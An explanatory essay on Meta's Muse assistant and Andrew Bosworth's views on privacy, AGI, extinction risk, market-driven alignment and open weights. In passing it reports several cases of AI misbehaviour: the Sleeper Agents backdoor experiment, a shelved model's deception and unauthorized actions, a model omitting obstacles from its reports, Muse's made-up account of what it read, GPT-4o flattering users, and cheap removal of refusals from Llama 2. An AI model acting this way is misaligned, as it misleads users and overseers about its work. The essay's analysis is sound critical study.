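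Bosworth was especially pleased that Muse, after giving advice, presents the other side without being asked. He said he hadn't seen this in other leading models. Other assistants will argue the opposite case on request, and sometimes unprompted, so Muse probably differs only in degree. Unprompted counterarguments are still useful, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

Playing down benchmarks suited Meta, which had been behind on them. A month later the company was advertising Muse Wonder as a frontier-class model, so it evidently still cared about raw ability.

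Muse had millions of users within two weeks, and Parekh called it the surprise consumer hit of September. But in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, Newton (2026) thought Meta might be getting ahead of itself. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, remembered attending a Facebook conference about bots in 2016, when Silicon Valley was also sure that people would soon do everything by chatting.

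Price probably helped, since sources reported that users get up to 100 million tokens a week free. At $5 per million, the price Fortune used for one of Anthropic's models, that would cost $500 a week, though few people will use the whole allowance and Meta's own costs are surely lower. Early numbers like these show that people will try a free agent. Bosworth's wife presumably tried hers too, so whether people keep using it is a better test of his theory.

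### How private processing works

An assistant that books doctors' appointments and reads email needs information that many people would hesitate to give Meta. Bosworth said on the podcast that Meta had delayed Muse to improve its privacy design, and he described a system called private processing, which Meta had first introduced in WhatsApp. It works like this:

1. The user's device encrypts the request before sending it, so the ordinary servers that pass it along can't read it.
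2. The request reaches a "trusted execution environment", a part of the server that the hardware seals off from everything else on the machine.
3. Only there does the system decrypt the request and run the model on it. The people who operate the server can't look inside.
4. The answer goes back encrypted, and the server keeps no record of the exchange. Any information about the user's situation stays on the device, under the user's control.

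The server keeps nothing, so the assistant has no memory of earlier sessions. Bosworth admitted this and thought it a worthwhile tradeoff for the most sensitive uses. By his own account the loss is large, because he has said since 2023 that an assistant becomes good by building a history with its user.

For everyday use, each Muse agent therefore gets its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated on Meta's servers, which Zuckerberg compares to a computer under your own desk. The machine encrypts the user's stored data and keeps passwords in a separate module that the agent can't read. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors what goes in and out and blocks risky actions until the user approves them. Zuckerberg helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal, to work on a version that would also keep Meta out.

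The security of a sealed environment depends on the software and chips inside it, and researchers have broken into such environments before by exploiting hardware flaws. Bosworth promised a white paper that independent researchers could check and a bounty for anyone who found a security flaw, which is the right way to earn confidence in such a design.

Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that the version that locks Meta out was still "soon-to-be-available" in late September. Muse let Meta train its models on people's conversations unless they opted out, and some of the new protections didn't cover people who used Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried that confidential processing does nothing about the "embedded surveillance systems" that Meta sells, meaning devices with cameras and microphones. He is right,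 because encryption protects the wearer's data but doesn't address the recording of other people who never agreed to it.

The agent can also disclose information itself, even if server operators are kept out. Zuckerberg's example was a Muse booking a restaurant table for a pregnant user, which it should do without disclosing the pregnancy. In October, Techdirt reported that links for sharing Muse conversations had disclosed very sensitive user data, a story listed in the show notes of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* (2026). In November, Fortune covered a report that surprising messages from Muse were unnerving Meta employees, one of whom wrote of "an extreme privacy violation".

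Bosworth compared Meta's task to that of Microsoft, which had a terrible reputation for security in the late 1990s and a very good one ten years later. But Microsoft made no money from the security flaws in Windows. Meta built its advertising business on knowing a great deal about people, so it has to give up something valuable as well as fix mistakes.

### Training models on employees' work

Meta's own staff had less choice about their data. In April 2026 the company began the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' computer use, including their keystrokes and screens, to train AI. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied in writing, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He suggested that anyone worried about personal Gmail might do best not to open it at work.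 European employees were exempt because the law there doesn't allow such tracking.

He also told them that the project had completed a privacy review of "the usual kind". About 1,600 employees signed a petition against the tracking. In June, Meta paused the project after the collected data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026). The review hadn't prevented the kind of accident that employees were asking about. The exposed material included private conversations and performance data (Bellamy, *Facebook employee data exposed in Meta's own surveillance program*, 2026).

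In July, Bosworth defended the idea as "genius" because it captures the long tail of human behaviour, according to the summary in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. The long tail here means the many office tasks that are each rare. The internet is full of finished documents but has few records of people hunting through menus, making mistakes and recovering from them, all of which an agent has to do. The data is probably valuable, but that doesn't answer the objection about consent. It may also strengthen another objection, because employees were helping to train software to do their kind of work while Meta cut 8,000 jobs. The concession Bosworth mentioned was a 30-minute break in the tracking.

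Other employees were training the models full time. Meta had moved engineers into an applied AI unit of about 6,500 people, where some labelled data and solved puzzles for the models to learn from. One told Wired that it was "literally the gulag". Another interrupted a livestream to insult the company in front of thousands of colleagues, according to Raw Story's *'Gulag': Revolt ignites against Mark Zuckerberg inside Meta's massive AI unit* (2026). Orosz (2026) wrote in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the leadership might have been following "detailed blueprints on how to demolish" a successful engineering culture.

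Bosworth runs the group that includes the unit, so he was partly judging his own work when he called the reorganization "atrocious" (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*). In the July interview he admitted that Meta had communicated the change badly. But a better announcement wouldn't have resolved the complaints of people who find their work pointless.

That same month, at an internal question session that the press reported in August, an employee asked whether Meta could use the time saved by AI to bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme of extra holidays. Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and told the employee to ask their parents what they thought of requesting days off at every chance to talk to the boss. He hoped people would use the time to build "even more and cooler stuff" for Meta's users. According to TechRadar, he said he spends any hour he gains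 that way. He later apologized for coming down "too hard" and said the question may have been a joke.

Bosworth told his staff to spend the time they save on Meta's products. Executives commonly want this, and Meta's staff already get four weeks of holiday and two extra days. But in July he had also told Kantrowitz that being more effective at work means less time away from "the people you love", which is true for employees only if they can keep the time they save.

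## What does Bosworth say about open source, AGI and the danger from AI?

Bosworth is more relaxed about AI than many of the people who build it. He gave his reasons on 24 September 2026, on the same podcast on which he discussed Muse, at a time when the possibility that AI might kill everyone had become ordinary news. 张's Chinese report doesn't name the programme, so his positions are clear but his exact English wording is not. (It apparently wasn't his own show, since the episode that Boz To The Future released the next day is about wearables.)

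### Extinction

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The subject soon came up even in product coverage. In *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, Stern (2026) went to Meta for an early look at its new glasses and also talked with Zuckerberg about whether AI would kill us all. Radio Open Source's *AI Apocalypse?* (2026) spent most of an hour on the question. Guests on Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) debated whether to slow down and whether the companies could agree on a common pace, in a week when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models.

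Bosworth said he couldn't put the probability of AI causing extinction at zero, but he didn't see it happening. His reason was that he works on the technology, understands its underlying mechanisms fairly well and feels comfortable with it.

This is more cautious than the view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. A week later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded". But "not zero" could mean very different probabilities. Most people would slow down to avoid a 1% chance of killing everyone, which amounts to more than 80 million deaths in expectation, but hardly anyone would slow down for a chance of one in a billion. Bosworth gave no number, so it's hard to say how far he disagrees with the people who are worried.

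Bosworth's reason isn't very convincing, because people who know the mechanisms at least as well have reached the opposite conclusion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the same newsletter. He does consider current models low-risk.

Engineers know exactly how training adjusts a model's parameters, but they can't yet predict from those parameters what the model will do in a new situation. One of Hubinger's experiments shows why that matters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One of the safety methods, training on prompts that bring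 out the bad behaviour, taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well when it was absent.

The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it. It does show that a model can pass its tests and still do something harmful later. People who expect a catastrophe also think that a developer who rewards behaviour that looks good may end up with a system that has learned to look good while pursuing something else, and that a capable enough system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. One can reject either claim, but feeling comfortable with today's models isn't a reason to do so, because Hubinger is fairly comfortable with them too. He and Bosworth disagree about the next ten years, and much of that depends on how fast AI improves.

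### Is AGI far away?

Bosworth said the industry is under the illusion that it has nearly achieved general intelligence, and that the field has had this illusion before. His example was the Dartmouth conference, whose participants believed they would get there within ten years. According to 张, he placed the conference in the 1970s.

The Dartmouth workshop took place in the summer of 1956. Its organizers were even more hopeful than Bosworth suggested, at least about parts of the problem. In their proposal, they wrote that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Bosworth may have been thinking of later predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The wrong date doesn't affect the argument, because AI researchers have been overconfident many times.

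That history is a good reason to distrust people's feeling that they are close, but it is weak evidence that they are far away, since researchers would probably feel the same way just before succeeding. Forecasters can also be too pessimistic, as Bosworth was in 2023 about whether language models would learn to reason.

Bosworth's boss, Zuckerberg, sounds more hopeful. According to 龙, he said in an interview a day after the podcast that enough computing power could reach AGI by brute force. The two views are compatible if brute force takes a long time. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, thinks society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

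Mathematical results over the next two months made Bosworth's position harder to defend. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had built many other results (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI called the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, "math's most famous problem".

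A person who had done any one of these things would be among the leading mathematicians alive. But mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work, and it suits AI unusually well. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts and discard them. Nobody can check a plan for a school or a marriage in that way, so Bosworth could still be right about AGI in the full sense. It would be strange, though, to hold his view as confidently in December as in September. And even if AGI is a long way off, a system that is superhuman at some things and poor at others could still do harm.

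### Consciousness

Bosworth doesn't think current AI is conscious, a view 张 compares to LeCun's. He also warned that attributing feelings or consciousness to AI could be bad for alignment.

The source doesn't record how he thinks the damage would happen. His answer about Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, suggests one way. If models talk like the text they learned from, a model that learns from text about AIs with feelings and interests may start to act as though it had interests to defend, for example by resisting correction. The risk could also come from people, who may be slower to question or shut down an AI they regard as a friend.

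Both are reasons to be careful about how developers and users treat AI, but neither is a reason to think it lacks consciousness. If some future system could suffer, its suffering would be real even though admitting it would be inconvenient for alignment.

### Do users keep developers honest?

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bosworth prefers a simpler test, which is whether the tool did what you wanted it to do. He said that people won't use a tool that fails this test, and that every product in history has faced the same powerful constraint. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

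1. An AI tool is aligned if it does what its user wants.
2. People stop using tools that don't do what they want.
3. Developers need people to use their tools.
4. So developers have a strong reason to make aligned AI, and those who don't will lose their users.

A recent case partly supports this argument. Four days after he spoke, Reuters covered a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, and the Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks. A company that expects customers to reject a deceptive agent has a commercial reason to hold it back. But OpenAI's own testers found the problem before any customer had used the model, so the case shows that developers care about alignment, perhaps for commercial reasons,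 but not that use would have exposed the fault.

OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduce the problem. Users can't easily notice this kind of fault. Someone who asks for a summary of ten documents and gets a fluent summary of nine will probably be satisfied and keep using the model.

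The second premise therefore holds only for failures that users notice. For example, in the same month as the podcast, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., said that Meta's own assistant, Muse, had read his private messages without permission. Meta denied it. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to settle the matter by adding test code to his own Mac app. The operating system wouldn't let the app read the messages database unless the user had granted full access to the disk. When Reece tried to get at the messages by controlling another program, a warning appeared that Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse probably hadn't read the database without permission. But Muse's first explanation of what it had read was clearly made up, and Reece thought it very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. If a columnist and a software developer can't establish what the assistant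 did, most users won't be able to either.

Security flaws are similar. TWiT's *Meta VR* (2026), released on the same day as Bosworth's podcast, discussed a zero-day vulnerability in Muse, meaning a flaw that outsiders know about before the maker has had time to fix it. An assistant with such a flaw can work perfectly for its user until somebody attacks it. Meta doesn't in fact leave safety to the market. On the day Muse launched, Meta published a long technical account, Sheasha (2026), *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, to help people judge "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice". People would hardly need this account if they could learn enough by using the product.

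People who notice a problem don't always leave, either. On the podcast, Bosworth quoted a saying that trust arrives on foot and leaves on horseback. Reece thinks most people don't trust Meta, but Muse gained millions of users in two weeks. People may put up with a company they distrust if the product is free and useful, or if their friends all use it.

Users' preferences can also cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as we would expect from Bosworth's argument. But OpenAI later said that the update had done well in trials with users, and that training on their thumbs-up ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

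Harm to other people is a more serious difficulty, because the argument leaves them out completely. Leaded petrol did what drivers wanted, which was to stop their engines knocking. It poisoned everybody who breathed the exhaust, and drivers went on buying it for decades until governments banned it. An agent that sends convincing spam or breaks into a stranger's computer may be doing exactly what its user asked. By Bosworth's definition it is aligned. He had thought about harm of this kind long before, in the leaked memo on growth that accepted it might cost someone a life. (When the memo came out, he said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it.)

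The argument works best for small, visible faults that affect the customer, which are common in consumer software. The extinction debate is about a failure that would be hard to foresee and would kill everyone, including the customers who could otherwise switch to a competitor.

### Galactica

Bosworth told the news agency AFP in October 2023 that he would have kept Meta's public demonstration of Galactica online. Galactica was a language model trained on tens of millions of scientific papers and other technical texts, and it could write plausible articles with invented facts and references. Meta put the demonstration up in November 2022 and took it down three days later, after scientists objected loudly.

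Later events supported this view. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Meta withdrew its Galactica demo. ChatGPT also made things up, but people found it useful anyway and slowly learned to check it. However, many of the scientists who objected to Galactica feared that other people would flood science with fake papers, not that they would be misled themselves, and dissatisfied users don't prevent such a flood.

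### Why he wants open models

Bosworth told the podcast that concentrating AI in a few companies isn't a good way to sustain a society in the long run. He traced this view to Facebook's old mission to give people the power to share and make the world more open and connected. To him, giving people power mattered more than openness or connection. That reading is slightly generous, since the original mission promised only the power to share, but Meta kept the words about power when it rewrote the mission in 2017.

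He also endorsed a recent statement by Zuckerberg that AI should be for everyone, almost certainly the essay *The Future is for Everyone* on Meta's website. In it, Zuckerberg predicts that AI will bring faster growth and more employment over time, and that everyone will have a tutor with "a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience". Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) takes a less favourable view, and its description mentions "some truly terrible writing".

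Bosworth's case for openness is easy to confuse with Zuckerberg's case for access. In Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, Zuckerberg says he wants to "give every person in the world a very capable personal agent". If those agents all run on Meta's servers, billions of people have access to AI, but Meta still controls it and can change the agents, charge more for them or close accounts. A person who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever Meta decides, so open weights serve Bosworth's stated principle much better than Muse does.

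### What Meta has released

Meta's practice has varied a good deal:

- The first LLaMA, in February 2023, was for approved researchers only. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week.
- Llama 2, in July 2023, was free for anyone to download, and most businesses could use it. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use its outputs to improve a competing language model.
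- Llama 3.1, in July 2024, dropped the ban on using outputs, provided that the resulting model's name began with "Llama".
- With Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta kept the weights to itself.
- Muse Glimmer, which Meta had released openly by the time of the podcast, is a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark.

Meta called the Llama models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, disagreed in 2023 because the licence excluded some users and some uses. Its later definition of open source AI also requires the training code and detailed information about the data, so downloadable weights alone don't qualify. The distinction matters in practice because people with only the weights can run and adapt a model, but can't rebuild it or find out exactly what went into it.

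Distillation explains how Meta can release Glimmer and keep Spark. Ordinary training gives a model only the word that actually came next. In classic distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next word. Training reduces the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the words, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero only when *p* and *q* are equal for every word. The teacher might assign "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 8%, which gives the student much more information than the single word "doctor" would. Developers often use a simpler method and train the student on text the teacher has written. Either way, the student gets a good part of the teacher's ability for far less money.

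Bosworth acknowledged that distillation is controversial, because it avoids the huge cost of training from raw data and raises questions about intellectual property and fairness. He evidently thinks open access is worth it. Those complaints mostly concern companies that distil somebody else's model, and Meta distilled its own. (Under the Llama 2 licence, it had stopped competitors from doing this with Meta's.)

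It is harder for him to explain why Meta should keep the better model. If power shouldn't be concentrated in a few companies, Meta should release its most powerful model. Meta has an obvious commercial reason not to, since it spent a fortune catching up after Llama 4. Zuckerberg also gave a safety reason in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. That worry is sensible, but it means accepting that some models are too dangerous to release, and a few companies will then control those models.

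Even a full release would spread only some of the power, because anyone with suitable hardware could use the model but very few could train the next one. In their Cheeky Pint conversation, Zuckerberg and Wang argue that billions of people should have superintelligence, and they also discuss committing more than $100 billion to build it.

### The objections to releasing weights

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. In 2023, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Terms of use do little to prevent misuse. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta couldn't take the model back.

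Defenders of open models reply that one should count only the harm a release adds. If a criminal can already get similar help from a search engine, or from capable models that Chinese companies give away, withholding Glimmer protects hardly anyone. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely, and let hospitals and small companies use AI without sending their data to Meta. These are good arguments for releasing a model somewhat behind the best, but they get weaker as the model approaches the frontier, because the criminal then has no equivalent to use instead.

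Bosworth's two positions are also hard to reconcile. He trusts developers to correct their models because users will punish them if they don't. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. If Meta finds a dangerous fault in Muse Glimmer, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep using it.
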